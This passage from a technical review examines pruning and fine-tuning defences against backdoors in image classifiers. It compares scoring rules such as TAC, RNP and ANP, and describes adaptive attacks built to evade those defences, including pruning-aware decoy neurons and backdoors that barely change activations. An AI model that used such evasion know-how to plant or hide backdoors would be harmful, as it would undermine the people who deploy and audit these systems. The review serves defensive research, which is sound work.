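with $\mu$ and $\mathrm{sd}$ the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer. The only setting is $u$, for which Iwahana and colleagues used 3, following the original paper. If the norms in a layer of 512 channels followed a bell curve, about 0.7 channels would cross that line by chance, so the rule will sometimes remove a channel from a perfectly clean network too.

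The bound and TAC are related mathematically. The definition of the Lipschitz constant gives

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k \;\le\; \|F_k\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\cdot\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\|x-T(x)\|_2 ,$$

so a channel with a large TAC must have a large bound, particularly when the trigger is faint. The reverse doesn't hold, since a steep channel may be steep in a direction that has nothing to do with the trigger. Zheng and colleagues plotted the two quantities against each other in every layer of their BadNets model and found a strong correlation, and most of the channels with extreme TAC also had abnormally high bounds. That is one attack on one network. The correlation may also come partly from scale, because a channel with larger incoming weights reacts more strongly to any change in the image, harmless or not.

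### Scoring neurons by unlearning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, start by damaging the network on purpose. Their method, RNP, has three steps. First, the defender takes a small clean set (500 images for CIFAR-10) and trains the network backwards on it, changing all its weights $\theta$ so as to increase the error:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y)\big].$$

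This stops when accuracy on those images is near chance. Li, Lyu and colleagues expect it to erase mainly the ordinary abilities, because the images contain no trigger and the two tasks are largely independent. Second, the defender freezes the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and tries to restore accuracy with nothing but one mask value per filter:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),y)\big].$$

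Third, the defender prunes from the original network the filters whose masks ended up near zero. In one BadNets model, pruning 41 neurons this way reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.20%.

The second step has to be coarser than the first. If the defender could readjust every weight, the recovery would undo the damage without revealing which filters carry the backdoor. It is less clear why the masks of backdoor filters should fall. Li, Lyu and colleagues say that the recovery repurposes backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features, but a filter that had become useful ought to keep a high mask. They also find that after the unlearning, the network tends to give the attacker's target label to every clean image, which suggests a simpler explanation. Because the masks start at 1 and cannot go higher, the recovery can only turn filters down, and the quickest way to restore accuracy is to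 turn down the ones that push everything towards the target class. If this is right, RNP finds the filters that produce the target label once the clean features are gone, which is closer to a causal criterion than quietness or steepness.

Two-stage backdoor defense (TSBD), which Weilin Lin and colleagues published in 2024, also unlearns on clean data but skips the recovery. Its score is the neuron weight change, the difference between a neuron's weights before and after the unlearning:

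$$\mathrm{NWC}_k = \|\hat w_k - w_k\| .$$

Defenders suspect the neurons that change the most. Following the original settings, Iwahana and colleagues took the top 15% of neurons, pruned 70% of the most-changed weights within them, and fine-tuned the rest.

RNP assumes that backdoor neurons survive unlearning largely intact, while TSBD assumes that they change the most. These assumptions seem contradictory, but both could hold if unlearning preserves the function of the backdoor neurons while enlarging their weights. This would fit the unlearned network's tendency to predict the target class, and Wu and Wang's finding that the easiest way to make a backdoored network fail is to push it towards that class. But anything else that makes a neuron's weights change quickly would also raise its TSBD score.

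### Looking for the backdoor with the suspects left in

All the rules so far pick neurons to remove without testing whether those neurons could run the backdoor by themselves. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) include this test in the search by learning a mask and its inverse together. The mask prunes the backdoor filters and keeps the clean ones, and the inverse does the opposite.

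If every filter had to belong to one side or the other, both halves would be broken networks. Dunnett and colleagues therefore give each filter a preliminary mask value $a$ and a selection value $s$, both between 0 and 1, and compute

$$a' = g(a-0.5) + s\,g(0.5-a), \qquad \bar a' = g(0.5-a) + s\,g(a-0.5),$$

where $g$ is a steep S-shaped function that is close to 0 for negative inputs and close to 1 for positive ones. When $s$ is near 1, the mask $a'$ and its inverse $\bar a'$ are both near 1, so the filter stays in both networks as part of a shared backbone. When $s$ is near 0, exactly one of the two networks keeps it: the masked network if $a$ is above 0.5, and the inverse network if it is below.

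The procedure first uses clean images to find filters that matter for the ordinary task. It adjusts $a$ and $s$ until the masked network agrees with the original and the inverse network doesn't. Then it alternates between two problems. In the inner one, it searches for a perturbation $\delta$ of each clean image $x$ that changes the original network's answer and makes the inverse network give the same new answer:

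$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon}\; -\log\big(1-\langle \hat p, p\rangle\big) - \log\langle \hat p, \hat p_{\text{inv}}\rangle .$$

Here $p$ and $\hat p$ are the original network's output probabilities for $x$ and $x+\delta$, and $\hat p_{\text{inv}}$ are the inverse network's for $x+\delta$. The dot product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is near 1 when both outputs put nearly all their probability on the same class. Since the inverse network lacks the filters for the ordinary task, any wrong answer the two networks share probably comes from the backdoor. The outer problem adjusts the masks so that the pruned network classifies the perturbed images correctly again while the inverse network keeps misclassifying them.

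To see whether this worked, Dunnett and colleagues measured the share of perturbed images classified as the attacker's target class. The share was usually above chance (10% for CIFAR-10, 0.5% for TinyImageNet), and the higher it was, the lower the pruned network's ASR. So the filters in the inverse network often carried something like the backdoor.

This comes closer to testing sufficiency than the other rules do, but the test isn't independent, because the outer problem explicitly rewards the inverse network for reproducing the behaviour. Its success is therefore partly a result of the training. The perturbations also aren't the real trigger. Small perturbations can fool clean networks too, and the limit $\epsilon$ was set to 1, which constrained the search very little. Because the inverse network keeps the shared backbone, the test can show at most that the suspected filters are sufficient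 in combination with it. A researcher who has the trigger could check directly whether the backdoor still works by running the inverse network on images that contain the trigger.

### Working backwards from the output

Iwahana and colleagues try to reconstruct TAC itself, but only in the latent representation, meaning the layer just before the classification layer. There they use two properties that a trigger's effect ought to have. It should be small, because attackers keep their triggers inconspicuous, and it should be enough to send any image to the target class. So for each class $k$ they look for the smallest single shift $s_k$ that, added to the latent representation $\hat x_i$ of every clean image, makes the network answer $k$:

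$$s_k^* = \arg\min_{s_k}\tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^{\top}(s_k+\hat x_i)\ge 0 \;\text{ for all } j\ne k \text{ and all } i.$$

The vector $w_j$ holds the weights that connect the latent neurons to class $j$, and each constraint requires class $k$ to score at least as high as class $j$ on image $i$. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. With 2,500 clean images and ten classes there are 22,500 constraints, but for each rival class only the image hardest to move to class $k$ matters, so nine constraints remain.

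The defender doesn't know the target class, so Iwahana and colleagues compute the shift for every class and look for one that is unusually short. Backdoor training moves the boundary of the target class closer to the clean images, so a shorter shift is enough to cross it. They standardize the lengths by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For the BadNets model on CIFAR-10, the target class was at −2.35 and the next lowest class at −0.44. For a clean model, the two lowest values were −1.48 and −1.25. The method picked the right class in all 18 combinations of six attacks and three datasets. The cut-off was −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but −3.5 for TinyImageNet, where a clean model already reached −2.45. The defence then fine-tunes the network to classify the clean images correctly even after the shift. Using the shift to choose neurons for pruning worked less well and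 left an average ASR of 46% on CIFAR-10.

### How well the rules agree with TAC

Iwahana and colleagues tested their claim that the existing rules match TAC poorly by measuring the overlap between the top K% of latent neurons by TAC and the top K% by each rule. Two random selections of 10% would share about 10% of their members. Among the older methods, RNP matched TAC best and was fairly stable. At small K, it selected a large share of the high-TAC neurons on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but only a small share on TinyImageNet. The smallest-shift method had high overlap at small K on all three datasets.

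The comparison somewhat favours the smallest-shift method, which was designed for the latent layer, whereas ANP, CLP and RNP score filters throughout the network. A rule might correctly identify the filter that first detects the trigger, several layers earlier, but this comparison would not count it. Iwahana and colleagues justify using the latent layer on the grounds that anything earlier must pass through it to reach the output. That makes it a good place to measure the trigger's total effect, but not necessarily the best place to find where the backdoor starts.

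### Response and effect

The bigger problem is that TAC, which serves as the answer key, measures how much a neuron responds to the trigger, and a neuron can respond strongly without affecting the output. Zheng and colleagues accurately describe TAC as reflecting the trigger's effect on a channel. Xu and colleagues go further and write that neurons with higher TAC "contribute more to the backdoor behavior", and Iwahana and colleagues treat TAC as measuring each neuron's contribution to the attack. Both are claims about a neuron's effect on the output, but the TAC formula doesn't include the output.

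In the small networks, a neuron's scores can differ greatly from its effect on the output. If version A has a third neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(10t)$, with an outgoing weight of 0, that neuron fires strongly on the trigger but doesn't affect the output. The table compares the scores with the effect of cutting each neuron, assuming ten equally common classes.

| Neuron | Does cutting it stop the backdoor? | Mean clean activation | Weight norm (CLP) | TAC | Smallest shift |
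|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trigger neuron | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| A: class neuron | no | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| A: unread neuron | no | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B: trigger-only neuron | no | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B: shared neuron | yes, but it also ends recognition of the target class | 1.1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.50 |

In version A, TAC ranks the unread neuron first, with ten times the value of the trigger neuron, which causes the backdoor. CLP also ranks the unread neuron first, so the two methods agree on the wrong cause. Fine-pruning does not distinguish the two neurons. In version B, TAC correctly ranks the shared neuron above the trigger-only neuron, while fine-pruning would remove the trigger-only neuron first.

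A neuron's scale is also partly arbitrary. Replacing $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(3t)$ triples the neuron's TAC and weight norm without changing the network's outputs.

The sign of a neuron's change matters too. Version A's twin, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c+t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(c-t)-1.5$, has two neurons that each change by 1 when the trigger appears, so the original formula gives them the same TAC. But the trigger works partly by lowering the second neuron's activation, and pruning that neuron lowers it permanently. A defender who pruned by TAC alone could therefore produce the backdoor's effect on every image.

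In the latent layer, there is a simple way to turn response into effect. Iwahana and colleagues approximate the network's output on a triggered image by adding the signed TAC values to the clean representation. If $p$ is the target class, the trigger then raises its lead over another class $j$ by

$$\sum_k (w_{p,k}-w_{j,k})\,\mathrm{TAC}_k .$$

Each neuron contributes its response multiplied by the difference between its outgoing weights, so a neuron with a high TAC and equal weights to both classes contributes nothing. No such formula exists for earlier layers, because the signal still has to pass through other non-linear functions. The only way to find a neuron's contribution there is to intervene.

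The smallest shift already includes this weighting. The quadratic program's solution is always a sum of the vectors $w_k-w_j$ with non-negative coefficients, so an unread neuron gets 0, however strongly it fires. When Iwahana and colleagues plotted the shift against TAC for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two were strongly correlated. This is indirect evidence that in ordinary backdoored networks, the neurons that respond most to the trigger also tend to have outgoing weights that favour the target class. Networks full of unread neurons like the one in the table are possible, but little in training favours them.

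Pruning high-TAC neurons usually does weaken the backdoor, which answers the criticism more directly. Xu and colleagues set to zero the weights of every neuron whose TAC exceeded a threshold, and varied the threshold. For each of ten established attacks, some threshold gave a low ASR while clean accuracy stayed high. For Grond, the same pruning reduced clean accuracy. So for the established attacks, the set of strongly responding neurons contains something that the backdoor depends on and the ordinary task can mostly do without.

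This evidence is about sets of neurons, though, not single neurons. A group of 30 high-TAC neurons may contain five that carry the backdoor and 25 that only respond to it, and pruning all 30 would look the same as pruning the five. Xu and colleagues also used the trigger to choose the best threshold, measuring both ASR and accuracy. This is a valid way to show that a separation exists, but it overstates what a defender without the trigger could achieve. It also leaves open whether pruning an equal number of other neurons would have worked as well.

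## Removal experiments: what happens when the suspected neurons are cut

Before combining pruning with fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues tested pruning by itself on three backdoored networks. A face-recognition network, trained on pictures of 1,283 people, identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A spoken-digit recogniser answered one digit too high when a certain noise was present, so a "3" became a "4". A traffic-sign detector mislabelled any sign with a Post-it note on it, but the backdoor didn't target a specific wrong label.

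In each network they cut the channels of the last convolutional layer one by one, starting with the least active, while checking clean accuracy. Pruning had roughly three phases. At first neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate changed, because the neurons being cut were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. Then the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held. Finally the cuts reached neurons that ordinary inputs use, and clean accuracy fell too. When they stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

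The backdoor's success rate dropped only after pruning had removed 68 to 82% of the layer. In the speech network, whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels, that is at least 174 channels. Clean accuracy survived, so general damage to the network does not explain the drop. But the result is weak evidence of which removed neurons mattered.

Many small contributions can produce the same sudden drop in ASR as one crucial neuron, so the neuron cut just before the drop may not be more important than the others. Suppose that ten trigger neurons each add 0.2 to a triggered image's score for the target class, that the score would be −0.5 without them, and that the network answers "target" when the score is above zero. The full network's score is 1.5. After seven cuts the score is 0.1 and the answer is still "target". The eighth cut lowers the score to −0.1 and ends the backdoor, although the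 eighth neuron contributed exactly as much as the first. Putting the earlier neurons back while leaving the last one out would distinguish this case from one in which the last neuron was crucial.

### Two interventions at once

Fine-tuning on clean data looks like a simpler remedy, since it needs no list of suspects. Liu and colleagues explained why it often fails. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$, input $h$ and output $a$, which feeds the next layer's sum $z$ through an outgoing weight $v$. On one training example, the gradients that fine-tuning follows are

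$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial a}\,\mathbf 1[w^{\top}h+b>0]\,h,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial v}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z}\,a .$$

If the neuron is off, the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ and the output $a$ are both zero, and so are both gradients. A neuron that is off on every clean image stays exactly as the attacker left it. (Many training recipes also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would still affect it, but slowly.)

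The ASR under each treatment, in percent, was as follows.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77 | 13 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 35 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and it raised the traffic-sign network's accuracy by 2.4 points. For speech and signs, pruning seems to account for most of the drop in ASR, while fine-tuning repaired the accuracy and lowered the ASR a little further. In the face network, either treatment alone was enough, so the success of the combination can't be credited to the cut neurons. The face result is also hard to reconcile with the gradient argument, which predicts that fine-tuning leaves dormant neurons alone. Liu and colleagues used this network to illustrate backdoor neurons that are dormant on clean images,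 yet fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely. Perhaps the neurons were quiet on average but fired on some clean faces, or perhaps fine-tuning changed other weights that the backdoor depended on.

Later tests give less support to the pruning step. Xu and colleagues applied both fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning to ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 12 different backdoors. The average ASR was 56% after fine-pruning and 43% after plain fine-tuning, although fine-pruning used five times as many clean images. Plain fine-tuning gave the lower ASR for nine of the 12 attacks. The two defences may differ in other settings, so these results don't prove that pruning did harm, but they show no clear benefit from it.

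One likely reason is that current versions of fine-pruning cut too little. Iwahana and colleagues removed 20% of the neurons, whereas the original networks had to lose at least 68% of a layer before pruning had any effect. In *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, Li, Yu and Yi found that fine-pruning cut 88 dormant channels from the last convolutional layer of a backdoored ResNet-18, about 17% of the layer. None of them were among the channels whose removal would have weakened the backdoor.

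### Forty-one neurons, and the wider tests

RNP's best case is much more precise. Cutting 41 neurons, fewer than 1% of the network's total, removed the backdoor from the BadNets model, and Li, Lyu and colleagues measured a loss of only 1.2 points of clean accuracy. ANP needed to cut 94 neurons against the same attack. Across 12 attacks, RNP cut between 28 and 155 neurons and left an average ASR of 5.0%. Removing a backdoor by cutting so few neurons is far better evidence that it is localized than removing it by cutting most of a layer.

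Other groups have not found it reliable. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, that four groups measured after six pairings of defence and attack, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence and attack | Li, Lyu and colleagues | Li, Yu and Yi | Xu and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, BadNets | 15.1 | 25.3 | 71.7 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning, WaNet | 68.9 | 69.7 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
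| ANP, Blend | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 91.1 |
| RNP, Blend | 0.3 | 0.5 | 58.0 | 89.1 |
| RNP, WaNet | 11.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 87.8 |
| CLP, WaNet | not tested | 4.1 | 2.1 | 100 |

The outcome depends heavily on which attack is paired with which removal method, and the pattern differs between papers. Fine-pruning handles BadNets much better than WaNet in the two left columns, but the reverse is true in the two right columns. Fine-tuning alone reduced WaNet's figure to 1.0% in Xu and colleagues' tests, so the low WaNet figures on the right are probably due more to retraining than to pruning.

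Part of the gap comes from tuning. Li, Lyu and colleagues tuned the rival defences for their best performance against each attack, and Li, Yu and Yi did the same for the four pruning methods they compared with their own. This tuning requires measuring the ASR, which a defender without the trigger cannot do. Xu and colleagues used the default settings from published code, and Iwahana and colleagues fixed one setting per dataset. The columns on the left therefore show what these methods can do when tuned using the trigger, and the columns on the right are closer to what a defender would get.

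Tuning can't explain the gap for ANP on Blend, where Xu and colleagues got 0.33% with default settings and Iwahana and colleagues got 91.12%. Their experiments differ in several ways:

- Xu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images, and Iwahana and colleagues 10%.
- The Blend trigger was random noise for Xu and colleagues and a picture of Hello Kitty for Iwahana and colleagues, in both cases mixed in at a strength of 0.2.
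- ANP had 500 clean images in one case and 2,500 in the other.
- Xu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.01, and Iwahana and colleagues for 100 epochs at 0.1.
- Iwahana and colleagues set ANP's perturbation budget to 0.3 and its pruning threshold to 0.2, while Xu and colleagues kept the code's defaults.

In the failed case, ANP evidently cut neurons that mattered more to the ordinary task than to the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 89.7%, compared with a drop from 94.4% to 93.6% in the successful case. A threshold that cut too few neurons would not explain the failure, because it would have preserved clean accuracy as well as the backdoor.

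The trigger may matter more. A network may be able to detect the edges and shapes in a picture of a cat with its ordinary filters, but noise detectors are less useful for its normal task. Xu and colleagues also tested a variant of Blend that does use the Hello Kitty picture, and ANP left an ASR of 68%. This fits that explanation, but the variant also includes triggered images with correct labels, meant to hide the backdoor, so settling the question would require changing one factor at a time.

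The results also vary with the dataset and the network. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, RNP had the worst average ASR of the five neuron-identifying defences on CIFAR-10 (63%) and the best on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs (14%). In tests by Xu and colleagues, CLP, which uses only the weights, cut WaNet's ASR to 2.1% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.8% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with a newer network design. Li, Lyu and colleagues report that RNP performs poorly when the attacker poisons 1% of the data or less, because the backdoor is then harder to separate from ordinary features.

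On WaNet (last column), CLP lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 10.2% and left the ASR at 100%. With ten equally common classes, a network would get these scores if it gave the target label to practically every image. The pruning seems to have made the trigger's effect permanent, as happens in the twin of version A when the defender cuts the neuron that the trigger would have silenced.

The opposite failure is a network so damaged that it no longer responds to anything in particular. When Iwahana and colleagues repeated their tests on ResNet-50, a deeper network, ANP reduced the ASR of the BadNets backdoor to 4.4% and clean accuracy to 15.4%. They also report a combined score, the defense efficacy rate,

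$$\mathrm{DER}=\tfrac12\big(1+\Delta\mathrm{ASR}-\Delta\mathrm{ACC}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop caused by the defence and negative drops count as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 50%. ANP's ruined ResNet-50 scores about 60%, so a user who read only this score would prefer it to the untouched model.

Failed defences tell us less than successful ones about whether backdoors are located in particular neurons. When a defence fails, cutting the neurons it chose was not enough to remove the backdoor, but cutting some other set may have been. RNP removed a backdoor by cutting 41 neurons, so at least one sufficient set exists in that model. But every group trains its own models, so a success in one laboratory can't show that the backdoor in another laboratory's model was equally easy to cut out.

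### Removal without a list of suspects

The best average results on CIFAR-10 came from defences that name no neurons at all. FT-SAM fine-tunes the whole network on clean images with a technique called sharpness-aware minimization, which solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

FT-SAM's inner step finds the small change $\epsilon$ to the weights $\theta$ that raises the loss most, and its outer step trains the network to keep the loss low despite that change. ANP solves a similar inner problem but uses the result to choose which neurons to cut, while FT-SAM adjusts all the weights. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) finds small changes to the images that fool both the backdoored network and the copy under repair in the same way, then trains the copy to resist them.

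Iwahana and colleagues measured an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.0% after FT-SAM and 1.1% after SAU. The average ASR after each of the five defences that pick out neurons was between 20% and 63%. FT-SAM reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point and SAU by nearly four.

A backdoor can therefore be removed without finding the neurons that cause it. Fine-pruning and TSBD retrain the network after cutting it, so when they succeed, the retraining alone may have removed the backdoor.

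Defences that don't locate suspect neurons can also fail. Feature shift tuning, another fine-tuning defence, left an average attack success rate of 39.9% in the same tests and had no effect on BadNets. On GTSRB, the average was 34% after FT-SAM, which left BadNets at 100%, and 0.1% after SAU.

Fine-tuning may remove a backdoor by acting mainly on a small group of neurons, even if the defender never learns which ones they are. Xu and colleagues compared the weights of 512 neurons near the end of a ResNet-18 before and after fine-tuning with FT-SAM. In the model with a BadNets backdoor, the weights of a few neurons changed far more than the rest. The success of fine-tuning therefore doesn't rule out that the backdoor was located in particular neurons.

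In one of the 12 attacks, the data-free backdoor attack (DFBA), the backdoor's location is known because the attacker writes it by hand into a single neuron in each layer except the last. Against DFBA, the four pruning defences left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 5%, and the five fine-tuning defences left 55%. Two of the fine-tuning defences did not reduce the ASR at all, though plain fine-tuning reduced it to 10%. Pruning was therefore more reliable against the one backdoor known to be in a few neurons, while fine-tuning mostly worked better against the trained backdoors, possibly because they are spread across more neurons.

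### Why single cuts do not add up

Li, Yu and Yi cut filters one at a time and measured the change in clean loss (CLC) and the change in backdoor loss (BLC), where backdoor loss is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. A filter with a positive BLC and a CLC of zero or less looks like an ideal target, since cutting it weakens the backdoor without raising the clean loss. A defender who could measure both might hope that the benefits of cutting all such filters would add up.

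The small networks show why this fails. Cutting version C's two trigger neurons one at a time understates their joint effect. With the usual logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ for a score $s$, cutting one raises the backdoor loss by 0.07, while cutting both raises it by 0.97, more than six times the sum of the single effects.

Adding up the effects of cutting single neurons can also overstate the effect of cutting them together. Suppose that in version A the trigger's signal has to pass through two neurons in successive layers. Cutting either one blocks the signal and raises the backdoor loss by 0.90. Cutting both also raises it by 0.90, although the single effects add up to 1.80. Real networks may well contain pairs like this, since Li, Yu and Yi found that backdoor neurons tend to have strong connections to backdoor neurons in the layer before.

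Each block in a ResNet adds its input to its output, so a signal in channel 7 of one block carries over into channel 7 of the next. Li, Yu and Yi saw the trigger activate almost the same channel numbers throughout the last two blocks of a ResNet-18. If several layers add the trigger's signal to the same channel, cutting the filter in one layer leaves the signal from the others, much as in version C. Li, Yu and Yi therefore cut a channel from a whole group of layers at once.

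Their method, optimized neuron pruning (ONP), avoids adding up single effects by searching for a good combination. A program that learns by trial and error cuts a few filters at a time, and after each step receives the reward

$$R=e^{-\mathrm{CLC}}-e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{BLC}},$$

which is high when the clean loss stays low and the backdoor loss rises. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Both changes are relative to the network as the earlier cuts have left it, so a backup neuron earns its reward once its partner is gone. Because BLC needs a trigger and the defender has none, ONP first reconstructs one by searching for the smallest pattern that sends clean images to a single class. On CIFAR-10 it left an average ASR of 1.26%, and 0.58% when Li, Yu and Yi gave it the real trigger.

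ONP works well as a defence but is less informative about causes, because its reward does not discourage harmless extra cuts. In the last convolutional layer of one model, ONP removed 136 channels, including some that served only the clean task, while RNP and CLP each removed 33. Halpern requires that a cause contain nothing superfluous, so the 136 channels include a cause but are not one. A follow-up could shrink the set by restoring the channels one at a time and keeping out only those whose return revives the backdoor.

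### Controls and correct labels

The main results in all five papers compare defences with one another but not with random cuts, which a specificity test needs. How much this matters depends on the number of neurons cut. RNP's best result is unlikely to be luck, because 41 neurons chosen at random from the 4,810 in a ResNet-18 have less than a 1% chance of including any particular one. A random control would have been valuable in the original pruning experiments, because a random cut of 68 to 82% of a layer has a 68 to 82% chance of including any particular neuron. Such a cut would probably have stopped the backdoor too, so the test would have been whether it also ruined clean accuracy.

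Comparisons between defences sometimes provide an unplanned control for the number of neurons cut. Li, Lyu and colleagues tested defences against an attack that optimises its poisoned images until their internal features resemble those of the target class. ANP cut 199 neurons from the backdoored model, and clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 82.0%, but the ASR was still 74.8%. RNP cut 155 neurons and left an ASR of 1.8% and an accuracy of 90.9%. ANP cut more neurons and did more damage without stopping the backdoor, so RNP's success with this model must have depended on which neurons it chose.

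The ASR counts only the attacker's target label, so it can fall to zero while the network still misclassifies triggered images, for example by reading a stop sign as a "warning sign" instead of a "speed limit" sign. The new label also matters for the causal claim. If the suspected neurons only carried the trigger's effect, cutting them should return each triggered image to its correct label, as it does in version A. If an image gets a third label instead, either the trigger is still disturbing the network by another route or the cut has removed something that the ordinary task needed.

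Most papers in this group report only clean accuracy and the ASR, which isn't enough to distinguish these outcomes. The traffic-sign experiment by Liu and colleagues is an exception. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, so the ASR is one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. After fine-pruning, the ASR was 28.8% and clean accuracy was 87.3%, so the network labelled about 62% of the triggered signs correctly. That is up from less than 1% before the defence, but still 25 points below its accuracy on clean signs.

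Dunnett and colleagues call recovering the correct labels a "persistent challenge" for fine-tuning defences, even those that reliably remove the backdoor, and report that their invertible pruning masks do better. This would support localization, since a precise cut ought to leave the features of the original image intact. A fair test also needs to compare the result with a clean network's accuracy on the same triggered images. Even a network that never had a backdoor would get some of them wrong, because a patch can cover part of the object and Blend at a strength of 0.2 replaces a fifth of every pixel's value.

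## Adaptive attacks: backdoors built to break the defender's assumption

In most removal experiments, the attacker had done nothing to resist pruning. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to resist it. Pruning defences rest on the premise, in Dunnett and colleagues' words, that "specific subsets of convolutional components are responsible for backdoor behaviours". For a defence to work, its scoring rule must also find those components, and the network must be able to do its ordinary task without them. An attacker can break either condition while the premise remains true, so a failed defence does not by itself show that no specific components are responsible for the backdoor.

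### Decoys

In the 2018 paper that introduced fine-pruning, Liu and colleagues also designed a pruning-aware attack, which breaks the defender's assumption that the backdoor occupies idle neurons. The attack runs the backdoor on neurons that clean inputs also activate, and leaves the rest of the layer silent as decoys. In the last convolutional layer of the face-recognition network, about 84% of the neurons were silent on both clean and triggered images, and the others responded to both. About 15% of the neurons were active in the speech network (some 38 of 256 channels) and about 3% in the traffic-sign network.

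The same neurons can process clean inputs and carry the backdoor because a ReLU neuron's output varies in size. In version B of the small network, the shared neuron outputs 1 on an ordinary image and 2 on an image with the trigger. Liu and colleagues add that a trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate.

Pruning alone did badly against this attack. On the face task, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time the ASR came down. On speech, the two fell together, and pruning until the ASR reached 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55 points, compared with 4 points for the ordinary backdoor. On traffic signs, the ASR stayed high even as accuracy fell.

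This backdoor was still localized, running through somewhere between 3% and 16% of one layer. But the attack broke the link between a neuron being quiet and carrying the backdoor, and pruning could no longer remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. On the face task, pruning lowered accuracy far more than removing the backdoor requires. The task has 1,283 people to tell apart, so never predicting the attacker's target would lower accuracy by only about 0.1 points. A defender who can identify the target class would lose less accuracy by blocking that prediction than by pruning shared neurons.

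Liu and colleagues then tried fine-tuning. By their gradient argument, it should work better on this backdoor than on the ordinary one, because clean images activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so training can change them. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Network | Ordinary backdoor, fine-tuning only | Pruning-aware, no defence | Pruning-aware, fine-tuning only | Pruning-aware, fine-pruning |
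|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0 | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 43.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 92.1 | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The traffic-sign results fit the prediction, since fine-tuning barely affected the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the attack success rate of the pruning-aware one. The speech results go slightly the other way, and the face results are inconclusive because fine-tuning removed both backdoors. No treatment fully removed the traffic-sign backdoor. After fine-pruning, the network still classified only about 55% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones.

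In the speech row, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 52%, while fine-pruning left 0%. The pruning step probably cut some shared neurons as well as the decoys, although Liu and colleagues say that it removes only decoys from these networks. Removing decoys alone should make no difference to fine-tuning, because a neuron that is silent on every clean input receives no gradient and passes nothing on. Pruning stops only at a set loss of clean accuracy, so it can continue past the decoys.

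Liu and colleagues also treat the speech results as a game in which the defender's score is clean accuracy minus ASR. Fine-tuning scores 0.56 against the ordinary backdoor and 0.47 against the pruning-aware one, while fine-pruning scores 0.97 and 0.99. Fine-pruning is therefore the better choice against either attack. They thought an attacker might still succeed by finding a backdoored network already at a stable point of clean training, which fine-tuning would leave unchanged, and they had no proof that such networks don't exist.

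### Backdoor neurons that barely respond

Running the backdoor on busy neurons does not hide it from a defender who compares activations with and without the trigger, since a shared neuron still responds more strongly when the trigger is there. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, took on a defence of this type. It reconstructs the trigger, computes for each neuron

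$$\big|\bar a_k^{\,\text{clean}}-\bar a_k^{\,\text{triggered}}\big|,$$

the gap between its mean activations on clean and triggered images, and prunes from the largest gap downwards until the backdoor is gone. Tan and Shokri gave the defender the true trigger, so the test amounts to pruning by something very close to TAC.

Pruning had mixed success even against ordinary backdoors, which aren't designed to evade it. In a DenseNet (a convolutional network in which each layer feeds all later ones) trained on German traffic signs, it removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points. In an older, simpler VGG network trained on the same signs, accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor was removed. Pruning also failed on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Tan and Shokri left the two networks where pruning failed out of the rest of their pruning tests. That makes sense for studying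 an attack on a working defence, but the exclusions are also evidence about how often pruning works.

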